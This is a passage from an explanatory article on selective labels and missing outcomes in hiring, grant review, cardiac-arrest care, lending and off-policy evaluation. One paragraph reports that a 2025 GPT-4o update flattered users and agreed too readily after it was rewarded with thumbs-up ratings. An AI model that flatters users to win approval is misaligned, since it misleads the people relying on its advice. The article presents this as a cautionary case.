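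The study is therefore poor evidence that pleasing patients causes their deaths. But it gives hospitals good reason not to treat a high satisfaction score as a sign that a patient will live longer, and a developer who trained a system to give medical advice using such scores would be making that assumption.

### The thumbs-up button

Chatbot companies measure user satisfaction with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a reward signal based on these ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

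Before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and later called this the wrong decision.

This is a company's diagnosis of an update that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. It also describes how the model behaved, not what happened to the people who took its advice. But the direction of the effect matches the RLHS shopping experiments, in which training on immediate approval raised satisfaction and lowered the real benefit.

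### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Students, patients and chatbot users mostly describe an experience. A hiring manager tries to predict how someone will do in a job, so the manager's judgement might be a better guide to the later outcome.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that scored each applicant green, yellow or red. The vendor had built the test by matching earlier applicants' answers with their later performance. Managers saw the colours but could hire whomever they preferred. The late outcome was how long recruits stayed. This mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training and the median recruit left after 99 days.

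The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare changes at locations that had just adopted it with trends elsewhere. Recruits stayed about 25% longer once a location used the test. This is reasonable evidence that the test caused the increase, provided that its introduction did not coincide with other changes that affected how long recruits stayed.

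The researchers then looked at how often managers overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour, so a single hire could produce several exceptions. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, they divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Three greens remain unhired, so the yellow recruit accounts for three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have produced eight (two yellows times four greens), so the exception rate is 3/8, or 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

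Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse recruits. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. We would expect the opposite if managers overruled the test mainly because an interview had revealed something useful.

The result is a correlation, because no one randomly assigned managers to follow the test. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who faced similar applicants, but they could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow-rated applicant after every green-rated one had declined looks the same in the data as a manager who ignored the green-rated applicants. The pattern still held when they looked only at hiring rounds with at least as many green-rated applicants as jobs, where such refusals matter less.

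They also found a partial way round the selective labels problem. Managers sometimes passed over an applicant whom the firm hired in a later month, so they could see how long that applicant stayed. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, but this difference was too imprecise to mean much. The differences were clearer when a red had been hired instead. Passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds, and passed-over greens about 14% longer. These comparisons cover only applicants whom the firm eventually hired, who may have been the best of those rejected.

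Data on output per hour for 62,427 workers showed no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The data therefore don't support the idea that these managers accepted shorter service in return for better work.

The managers may still have learned something from interviews, and some of their exceptions may have been right, but on average the mistakes outweighed the good exceptions. These managers worked in recruitment and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and a manager's impression could well be more useful when the work is complex or depends on a team.

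### Grant reviewers, who do somewhat better

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asks panels of scientists to score proposals and then funds them roughly in order of score. Scores are percentiles, and lower is better. An analysis published in 2015 covered 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that the scores predicted later results. Among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, a score about ten points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. These differences remained after allowing for the applicant's previous publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers must have learned something from the proposal that was not on the applicant's CV.

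Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

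The two results are compatible. In the narrower group, each percentile point went with about 10 fewer citations, so a gap of ten points was worth nearly 100 citations on average, when the median grant had about 128. That is a large difference for an agency that funds thousands of projects. But individual grants vary so much that a single score reveals little about a single project, and a developer who used it as a label for that project would mostly be adding noise. (Fang and colleagues also could not adjust citations for the year of the award, as the original analysis did.)

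Both analyses cover only funded proposals. The original researchers deliberately left out rejected ones because a grant itself helps a scientist to publish, so comparing funded projects with unfunded ones would confuse the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money. This was sensible, but it leaves unknown whether the rejected proposals would have done worse. Rejecting hopeless proposals is probably the easiest part of a reviewer's job, and these data cannot measure how well reviewers do it.

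The grants with poor scores are also an unusual group. Fang and colleagues cite a government report that 13% of these grants in 2003–2007 went to proposals that had missed the normal cut-off. If officials funded the ones they found especially promising, the reviewers' scores will look less predictive than they are. But such projects often received smaller budgets, which would have the opposite effect.

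### Using experts' agreement as the missing answer

In all of these studies, researchers compared cases whose outcomes eventually became known. An institution never observes the outcome for an applicant it refuses, so it may want to use expert judgement instead.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes doing this only where experts agree. The method has three steps.

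1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded features. Selective labels are no obstacle here, because every case has a decision.
2. Find the kinds of case in which experts almost never take the decision that would reveal the outcome. The paper sets the limit at a 5% probability. For these cases, treat the experts' implied prediction as if it were the real outcome.
3. Train the final model on these cases together with those that have real outcomes. Optionally, give more weight to real outcomes from kinds of case that seldom have one.

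One study tested whether adding experts' confident decisions to the training data would make a model more accurate. It used 83,311 reports about 47,305 children from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide whether each report warrants an investigation. The delayed outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, which is known only for reports that staff chose to investigate. Adding the confident decisions made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff rarely dismissed a report with near certainty.

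In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that staff dismissed many more reports and were always right. A model trained only on real outcomes then did badly on the dismissed reports, and the new method corrected this. But the altered data had the method's main assumption built in, so the test shows that the method can pass on experts' knowledge when they are right, but not whether they are right in practice.

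If the experts share a mistake, the method copies it. Suppose a lender has refused all 100 applicants with a recent bankruptcy, and the method records all 100 as defaults. If only 20 would have defaulted, 80 labels are wrong, and there are no repayment records to correct them. Testing the model on the same expanded data would hide the error, because a model that predicted 100 defaults would get a perfect score on this group and a more accurate model would score lower. Consulting more loan officers would not help if they had all learned from the same manual. The paper acknowledges that consistency can come from shared misconceptions or biases, and leaves this problem for later work.

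Judges' agreement may not reflect a prediction. For example, every judge detains a defendant who is legally ineligible for bail, even a judge who expects the defendant to return to court.

### Recoveries that nobody could observe

Care after cardiac arrest shows how a shared mistake might arise and persist. Many patients reach hospital in a coma, and doctors often withdraw life support if they expect little recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether he or she would have woken. A doctor who wrongly believes that a certain test result rules out recovery will keep seeing patients with that result die, and their deaths will seem to confirm the belief.

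Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, asked 38 specialists from several countries to estimate the missing outcomes. The 2,391 comatose patients came from one hospital registry. 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had a known poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest as missing outcomes because doctors may have held back some treatments. Without further information, the share of patients who could have recovered could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have, to 86%, if all of them could have.

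Three or four specialists reviewed each case by video, with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each specialist then separately estimated the chance the patient would have had of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took 1,032 hours of the specialists' time. The table shows how often they agreed on whether that chance reached a given level.

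| Chance of recovery | All specialists below it | All at or above it | Specialists disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 | 227 | 686 |
| 5% | 988 | 70 | 373 |
| 10% | 1,228 | 18 | 185 |

Most of the estimates were low, and in 86% of cases every specialist put the chance below 10%. But at the 1% threshold, which earlier research with medical staff had identified as clinically relevant, they agreed in only about half of the cases. A rule that relied on agreement among the specialists would label 518 patients as having had practically no chance. It would give no definite label to the 686 on whom the specialists disagreed, and these are the patients for whom a doctor might most want a second opinion.

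To check the specialists' judgements, Elmer and colleagues showed them 34 cases again at least a year later. The typical answer did not change. This shows consistency, but a fixed misconception would also produce consistent answers. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The median estimate for these patients was a better than even chance of recovery, and the most pessimistic was between 25% and 50%.

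The second check is encouraging, but it was an easy test. The specialists saw information from these 30 patients' whole hospital stays, and by the end of a stay, recovery may have been fairly obvious. The check also included no matching patients who had received full treatment and failed to wake, so it could not show whether the specialists were too optimistic. Their judgements about the 1,431 patients cannot be checked. The specialists knew that these patients had died, and they had gained their expertise in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support and never learn whether they were right.

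*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these same estimates to train prediction models, on a slightly different selection of patients from the registry. The models minimise

error on known outcomes + λ × average of (f − p)²,

where f is the model's predicted chance of recovery for a patient whose outcome is unknown, and p is the average of the specialists' estimates for that patient. The number λ sets how much the specialists count, and at zero the model ignores them. A further setting gives extra weight to the known poor outcomes. The table compares three versions.

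| Training | Ranking of patients with known outcomes (higher is better) | Brier score for the same patients (lower is better) | Average distance from specialists' estimates, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Some weight on specialists | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on specialists | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The models ranked patients about equally well, so a hospital that checked only ranking would miss the differences between them. For patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the specialists' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because they were much higher. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, because that group excluded everyone who died after doctors withdrew treatment. The third model's predictions were close to the specialists' estimates but far too low for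 patients whose outcomes are known. Its Brier score for those patients was 0.407, worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving each of them a 50% chance of recovery.

Part of this conflict may come from missing information. The models used nine basic facts, such as age and heart rhythm, but not the brain scans that the specialists studied. Two patients can match on all nine even if a scan would show severe damage in only one of them. Better records might reduce the conflict, but they would not show which predictions were right for the patients who died. If the specialists are roughly correct, the first model could give families false hope. If they share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals, a model trained on their estimates will reproduce it.

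### Which judgements are worth using

Course ratings and satisfaction scores can help show whether a lecture was clear or a doctor listened, but in these studies they did not reliably predict later outcomes. The same is likely true of a thumbs-up. Grant scores were somewhat predictive of late results, as were specialists' estimates in the one narrow test available. Both came from people with relevant expertise who had examined the particular case and considered its prospects.

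Asking for a forecast is not enough, though, because the hiring managers were making forecasts too. The test they overruled had an advantage because its makers could compare earlier applicants' answers with how those people later performed. An institution can check its own experts in the same way by recording their predictions and waiting for the results. But the results will again leave out the refused cases, and applying the experts' record to those cases assumes that the experts are just as accurate about the people they turned away.

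## What records of past decisions can prove about the cases refused

An institution can use its records to put bounds on the outcome rate for all applicants without assuming anything about the people it refused. The hypothetical lender approved 600 of its 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those approved defaulted. If it had approved everyone, the other 400 could have added between 0 and 400 defaults. The overall default rate would therefore have been between 60/1,000 and 460/1,000, or 6% and 46%.

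Such a range is an example of bounds, the set of all answers that fit both the data and the stated assumptions. Manski's work on missing outcomes uses worst-case bounds like these. The range here is 40 points wide because the lender refused 40% of its applicants. A lender with a million applicants and the same approval and default rates would get the same range, 6% to 46%. Its extra records would reduce the random error in the end points but would still contain no outcomes for refused applicants.

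The range of possible default rates is much narrower for some groups of applicants than for others. In group A, the lender refused 50 of 500 people, so the default rate if it had accepted everyone would have been between 5.4% and 15.4%. In group B, it refused 350 of 500, and the range is 6.6% to 76.6%. If the lender loosened its rule, most of the new loans would go to group B, where it has less information about who would default.

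These figures also hold only if all 600 loans have been repaid or have defaulted. Early on, when 15 loans have defaulted and 585 are still running, the range for all applicants is 1.5% to 100%, since every running loan could still default.

### What an assumption buys

To get a narrower range, the lender has to assume something about the people it refused. The simplest assumption is that they would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants in the same group. That implies 3 defaults among the 50 refused applicants in group A (6%) and 77 among the 350 in group B (22%). Adding the 60 recorded defaults gives 140 out of 1,000 applicants, or 14%. This is higher than the recorded rate of 10% because most of the refused applicants belong to the riskier group.

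The assumption fails if the officers' interviews gave them information about repayment that the records lack. A weaker assumption allows for this by supposing that refused applicants would default at between one and two times the rate of approved applicants in the same group. The 400 would then add between 80 and 160 defaults, so the overall rate would be between 14% and 22%.

| Assumption about the refused | Defaults among the 400 | Default rate if the lender approved everyone |
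|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 400 | 6% to 46% |
| One to two times the rate of approved applicants in the same group | 80 to 160 | 14% to 22% |
| Same rate as approved applicants in the same group | 80 | 14% |

All three rows use the same data, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumptions. If the officers were turning away reliable people, the true rate could be below 14%.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For applicants with recorded features x, let δ(x) be the difference in default rate between the refused and the approved:

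δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

The default rate for everyone with those features is then

P(Y* = 1 | X = x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x) + P(D = 0 | X = x) × δ(x).

The lender can estimate everything on the right side of the formula except δ(x), so the analyst has to supply lower and upper limits for it. In group B, the formula gives 22% + 0.7 × δ. If δ is zero, there is no hidden confounding on average and the result is 22%. If δ can be anything from −22 to +78 points, the result is the worst-case range of 6.6% to 76.6%. The "one to two times" assumption puts δ between 0 and 22 points, which gives a range of 22% to 37.4%.

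The method still needs some overlap between the applicants approved and those refused. If the lender has never approved anyone with a recent bankruptcy, it has no default rate to multiply by two, and the range for those applicants stays at 0% to 100% unless the lender gets information from another source.

### Where the limits come from

A multiple such as "at most twice as risky" is usually a judgement, but other data can sometimes supply the limits. A lender may be able to find out whether refused applicants later defaulted on something else, such as a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a proxy outcome. The key assumption is that the proxy matches the real outcome as often among refused applicants as among approved ones with the same features.

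Suppose that 30% of the refused applicants in group B defaulted on a card, and that card and loan outcomes match for 90% of the approved. If the same match rate holds for the refused, the two outcomes would differ for 10% of them. If all of those people defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, the loan default rate would have been 20%. If they all kept up their card payments but would have defaulted on the loan, the rate would have been 40%. A range of 20% to 40% is much narrower than 0% to 100%, but it depends on the 90% match, which nobody can check among people who never got the loan.

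Differences between lenient and strict decision makers can also supply limits, if chance determines who handles which case.

A third approach assumes a limit on how much hidden information affected the past decision, instead of on how much it affects the outcome. In the "marginal sensitivity model", an analyst might assume that such information could at most double or halve an applicant's odds of approval, compared with the odds for everyone with the same recorded features. The lender approved 30% of group B, so an individual's chance of approval would have been between about 18% and 46%, depending on the officer's impression. By Bayes' rule, the refused applicants' default rate must then be between half and twice the approved applicants' rate, or 11% to 44%.

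Rambachan and colleagues show that several models of this type imply limits on outcomes. They prefer to state those limits directly, because it is hard to say how much an unrecorded impression swayed a judge or doctor years ago. In lending, applicants can also turn down an offer, so hidden information may have influenced their decisions as well as the bank's.

### How wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails

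An analyst can find the breakdown level, which is how large the difference between refused and approved applicants would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The analyst then doesn't have to defend one limit on that difference.

In the earlier example, where a repaid loan earned $1,000 and a default cost $3,000, lending was profitable as long as fewer than 25% of borrowers defaulted. In group B, 22% of approved applicants default, so lending to the refused ones stops being profitable once they are 25/22, or about 1.14, times as risky as the approved ones. An officer with even slight skill at judging character could produce a difference that large. In group A the breakdown level is 25/6, or about 4.2. Someone arguing against lending to those 50 people would have to believe that the officers had picked out applicants more than four times as risky as others with similar records.

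Rambachan and colleagues applied the idea to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third were funded, meaning the bank approved the loan and the applicant took it. The only outcome the study used was default within five months, which occurred in 2.0% of the funded loans. Some applicants may have turned the bank down because they had a better offer elsewhere, and the bank's records would not show why.

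The researchers trained a simple credit score on the funded loans. Its squared error (the Brier score) was 0.143 among funded loans. They then assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, and at most twice as likely. Under that assumption, the error across all applications could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182.

They also compared applicants below and above the median income. On funded loans, the error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group, a gap of 24%. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap only when unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default. Selection can therefore explain the gap only if the difference in default risk is at least that large. Even then, the gap might be real, though the data would no longer prove it.

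The score ranked borrowers about equally well in both groups, reaching 0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it on the ranking measure used earlier for the American mortgages. The higher squared error for lower-income borrowers could therefore reflect a different default rate, or predicted probabilities that were further off, rather than worse ranking.

The errors are also surprisingly large. If 2% of loans default, a score that gave every applicant a 2% chance of default would have a squared error of only about 0.02. The study is therefore better evidence of how the method works than of how well the bank predicts defaults.

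The assumptions can also change who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that used the upper limit of each applicant's risk, assuming that unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from the simple score to this one would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### How lenders fill in the missing outcomes

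Lenders have dealt with this problem for decades, and they usually want a single number. Reject inference is the credit industry's name for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid, and adding those estimates to the data for the next model. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, lists it as one of five typical steps in building a credit scorecard. There are several common methods:

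- Count every refused applicant as a default.
- Score refused applicants with a model trained on approved ones, and count those above a cutoff as defaults.
- Sort refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and assign defaults at random within each band, often at a higher rate than the model predicts. This is called parcelling.
- Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. If people like a given borrower had an 80% chance of refusal, that borrower counts 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, times.
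- Model the approval and the default together and allow for a correlation between their unexplained parts, an approach that goes back to Heckman.

Each method uses an assumption to pick one point within the bounds. Reweighting, for example, assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same features are equally risky. Under this assumption, statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random", although whether an outcome is missing can depend heavily on the recorded features. Parcelling can allow for refused applicants being riskier, but only if someone chooses the right increase in risk.

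The evidence for these methods is thin. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) lists 19 earlier studies. In seven of them, the outcomes of refused applicants were unknown, and four of the others used the same 12,208 applications. None of the reweighting studies it reviews found a significant improvement, and the results for Heckman's approach conflict.

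A lender normally tests a new model on approved loans kept out of the training data. That test leaves out the refused applicants whose outcomes the lender has guessed, so it can miss very bad guesses. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) could show this in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* because an online lender had approved 1,967 applications without scoring them first. In this sample 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans the lender had accepted in the normal way. The table shows how well models ranked borrowers in each set of loans, using the same measure as in the Australian study.

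| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Ranking on normally accepted loans | Ranking on randomly approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| All counted as defaults | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Parcelling | 0.728 | 0.804 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.736 | 0.807 |

Counting every refused applicant as a default looked slightly better than ignoring refused applicants when tested on accepted loans, but was far worse on the random sample. Parcelling came last on accepted loans but beat both of those methods on the random sample. Across 28 versions of the researchers' method, the models' ranking on accepted loans had almost no correlation with their ranking on the random sample (−0.0009), so a lender using the usual test on accepted loans to choose among them would have done about as well choosing at random.

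The researchers' method uses a simple model to guess outcomes only for refused applicants where its confidence is high, and leaves out those who look least like accepted borrowers. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version on the same lender's data. If the lender approved the safest 20–40% of applicants, an average of 22.1% of its loans would go bad with the new method, compared with 23.9% if it ignored refused applicants and 31.4% if it counted them all as defaults. Although their own method performed best, the researchers concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential".

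They had more success predicting how well a finished model would perform. They gave each refused applicant a default probability from an earlier scoring model, drew an outcome at random, and measured the new model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. Their estimates of ranking performance were typically off by about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for estimates based on accepted loans alone.

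This worked at a lender that approved loans automatically, so staff's unrecorded impressions had little influence. In simulations where staff overrode the score because of unrecorded information, the estimates became less accurate, though they were still more accurate than estimates from accepted loans alone. Heckman's approach produced better models than the new training method once staff overrode more than 20% of decisions. But a lender can't tell from its records how much unrecorded information affected its decisions, so it doesn't know which method suits it.

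The random sample also gives a rough idea of how much refused applicants can differ from accepted ones. This lender historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted loans went bad and 66% of all loans would have, then about 73–84% of the refused would have gone bad, roughly twice the rate among the accepted. This ratio is not directly comparable with the Australian breakdown level of 1.69, which concerns people with the same recorded features. The online lender recorded 2,409 features, which may explain much of the difference between its refused and accepted applicants.

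### Acting on a range

Lenders can often make a decision without an exact default rate, although a manager might find a range as wide as 6% to 46% useless and prefer a rough guess that at least leads to a decision. If the refused applicants in group A would default at one to two times the rate of the approved, their rate is between 6% and 12%. Lending to them is profitable anywhere in that range, so the lender doesn't need a more exact figure.

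Group B is harder to decide because, under the same assumption, its overall default rate could be anywhere from 22% to 37.4%, and lending stops being profitable at 25%. One approach is to choose the decision with the better worst case, and Rambachan and colleagues show how to do this with estimated bounds. If only the lender's profit counts, this approach favors refusing, which costs nothing, over approving, which in the worst case loses an average of $496 per applicant.

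Suppose instead that the rule also counts a harm of $1,000 whenever the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. As many as 78% of group B might repay, so the worst case for refusing is now $780 per applicant, and the cautious choice is to approve. Caution favoured refusal earlier only because the calculation left out the applicants' losses.

Comparing two rules can also be easier than measuring either one. Suppose a candidate policy would approve everyone in group A and no one in group B. A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. With no assumptions, the candidate would make between 456 and 856 correct decisions, and the past policy made between 540 and 940. These ranges overlap so much that they alone don't show which policy makes more correct decisions.

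But both policies refuse the same 350 people in group B, so they are right or wrong about the same people there, and those outcomes can't change which policy makes more mistakes. The policies disagree about only 200 people. Of these, 150 are borrowers in group B whose outcomes are known, and the candidate is wrong about 117 of them and right about 33. The other 50 are the refused applicants in group A. The candidate is less accurate than the past policy whatever those 50 would have done, because it makes 34 more mistakes if all of them would have repaid and 134 more if none would have.

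The candidate may still be more profitable, because a default costs the lender more than a missed customer. Giving up the 150 loans in group B loses only $18,000 of profit. If 6–12% of the 50 people in group A would default, lending to them earns $26,000 to $38,000. The candidate is less accurate but more profitable across that whole range, so the lender has to decide whether to judge it by accuracy or profit.

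Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, prove that comparing two policies directly never gives a wider range than bounding each one separately, and often gives a narrower one. They applied this comparison to about 48,000 records of patients whom doctors had considered for an extra-care programme. The doctors had used both an algorithm's risk score and their own impressions. The researchers tested whether the algorithm alone would do better, measured by the share of patients left out of the programme who did not need it.

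Guerdan and colleagues used the marginal sensitivity model to limit the influence of hidden information, because the ranges tend to be uninformative without such an assumption. Direct comparison showed that the algorithm alone did worse in every subgroup except white patients under 65. Separate bounds gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The records were synthetic but preserved the averages and correlations of the originals, and the researchers warn against judging the real programme by the result.

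### Proving that a fairer or more accurate rule exists

A regulator may want to know whether any other rule would be better, not just whether a particular one would. Under US employment law, for instance, a selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu and colleagues, in work first posted in June 2026, ask when incomplete records can prove that such an alternative exists.

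An algorithm can be judged on three measures, which are its error rate in each of two groups, such as two races, and the gap between the shares of each group that it selects. It is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm using the same inputs is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Missing outcomes make it hard to check whether the current algorithm is on the frontier, because each way of filling them in changes its error rates and those of all the alternatives.

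Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the case in which every missing outcome would have made the current algorithm's decision correct. This is the most favourable assumption for that algorithm, so if an alternative still performs better, the current algorithm is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes really are. They also show how to construct a single alternative that reduces errors in both groups, without widening the selection gap, under every possible set of missing outcomes.

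For example, suppose 100 applicants had recently moved house. Loan officers approved 80 of them, and 72 repaid. A new algorithm would refuse all 100. Even if we assume, in the algorithm's favour, that the 20 people the officers refused would all have defaulted, it makes 72 mistakes, whereas approving everyone would make 28 (8 known defaults and 20 assumed ones). Any other assumption about the 20 makes the algorithm look worse.

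An algorithm that passes this check may be on the frontier, or it may be a poor algorithm whose errors are in the cases with missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues provide an estimator for locating the frontier itself under the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. Their October 2026 draft did not yet include applications to real data.

The proof without assumptions covers yes-or-no outcomes, and it requires the records to contain both good and bad outcomes for every kind of case. It also has more power where past decision makers approved more cases. Suppose the officers had approved only 30 of the 100 movers and 27 had repaid. On the assumption most favourable to the algorithm, that all 70 people refused would have defaulted, it would make 27 mistakes and approving everyone would make 73. The algorithm would pass, although all 70 might have repaid.

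## Estimating a new policy from the decisions of an old one

If the refused applicants in each group would default at the same rate as the approved ones, the lender's range of 6% to 46% narrows to 14%. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a candidate policy would perform from the decisions of a past policy, usually relies on such an assumption. Its methods also handle harder problems than this example with two groups of 500 people, such as files with hundreds of features and medical treatments that involve a new decision every few hours.

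### Three estimators

For applicant i, let xᵢ be the recorded features, dᵢ the decision and yᵢ the recorded outcome. Let π₀(d | x) be the propensity of option d, which is the probability that the old policy chooses d for someone with features x, and let π₁(d | x) be the same probability under the candidate policy. The aim is to estimate V, the average outcome if the candidate policy made every decision. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) describes two basic methods and a way to combine them.

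The direct method fits an outcome model, q̂(x, d), which predicts the result of option d for someone with features x. It then averages the predictions over the n applicants:

V̂ = (1/n) × sum of q̂(xᵢ, π₁),

where q̂(xᵢ, π₁) is the average prediction for applicant i over the options the candidate might choose. In the lending example the model is just the default rate in each group. If the candidate approves everyone, the estimate is 500 × 6% + 500 × 22% = 140 defaults per 1,000 applicants. It is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples, if the model's predictions are right on average for every kind of applicant and every option the candidate would choose.

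Inverse propensity weighting needs no outcome model. It multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight:

V̂ = (1/n) × sum of wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = π₁(dᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(dᵢ | xᵢ).

The lender approved 90% of group A and 30% of group B, so the estimate is 27/0.9 + 33/0.3 = 30 + 110 = 140 defaults. Each member of group B had a 30% chance of approval and counts 3.33 times if approved, so each counts 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 time on average, as if the lender had approved everyone. The same cancellation works for any candidate policy, because π₀ × (π₁/π₀) = π₁. The cancellation requires that the propensities are correct and that π₀ is above zero wherever π₁ is.

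*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces this weighting to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The operators of a website that randomises its recommendations know the propensities because their software set them, but a bank with human loan officers has to estimate them from the records.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

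V̂ = (1/n) × sum of [q̂(xᵢ, π₁) + wᵢ(yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, dᵢ))].

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 10% default rate for everybody, which gives 100 defaults. Among the 450 borrowers in group A, the model predicted 45 defaults and 27 occurred, so the correction is −18/0.9, or −20. Among the 150 in group B, it predicted 15 and 33 occurred, so the correction is 18/0.3, or +60. The estimate is then 100 − 20 + 60 = 140. If the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes average zero, so weighting them incorrectly does not bias the estimate.

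| Outcome model | Propensities | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (6% and 22%) | Right (0.9 and 0.3) | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong (10% for all) | Right | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Right | Wrong (0.6 for all) | 140 | 100 | 140 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In practice, both models are usually a little wrong. The remaining bias is roughly the product of their errors, so an error of 10% in each leaves a bias of about 1%.

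### How many outcomes the estimate really uses

Weighting makes a few records count for many people, which makes the estimate less stable. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The lender has 450 outcomes with a weight of 1.11 and 150 with a weight of 3.33. The formula gives 1,000² / 2,222 = 450, so the 600 outcomes are worth about as much as 450 equally weighted ones.

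A candidate policy closer to the past policy reduces the effective sample size less. If the lender kept approving 90% of group A and raised approvals in group B from 30% to 60%, the weights would be 1 for group A and 2 for group B. The estimate would be 93 defaults on 750 loans, with an effective sample size of 536.

At the other extreme, someone from a group that the lender approved only 1% of the time has a weight of 100. In a file of 1,000 applicants, one default by such a person raises the estimated default rate by ten percentage points. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that this adds some bias but reduces variance. The doubly robust estimator uses the same weights, so it also depends on the effective sample size.

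### Applicants the lender never approved

Now suppose that 50 of the 500 people in group B had no credit file, and that the lender's rules barred anyone without one from borrowing. The 33 defaults then come from 150 approvals among the other 450, which implies 99 defaults if the lender had approved all 450. Adding 30 for group A gives 129. The 50 people without a file could add anywhere from 0 to 50 defaults, so the default rate for all applicants is between 12.9% and 17.9%.

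Each estimator still produces a single figure. Simple weighting gives 12.9%, because people with no chance of approval contribute no outcomes, which amounts to assuming that none of them would default. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 13.6%, which amounts to assuming that they would default at the average rate of everyone else. An outcome model that has learned only the group rates predicts a 22% default rate for them and gives 14.0%. The doubly robust estimator also gives 14.0%, because there are no outcomes for these people to correct that prediction.

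All of these figures fall within the range, and nothing in the records favours one over another. An analyst would probably notice this gap with only two groups and a written rule, but it is much easier to miss with hundreds of features, because an outcome model returns a prediction for any combination of features, even ones the lender always refused. The records do determine the result of a more limited candidate policy that approves everyone except these 50 people, which is 129 defaults on 950 loans.

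### What the loan officers knew

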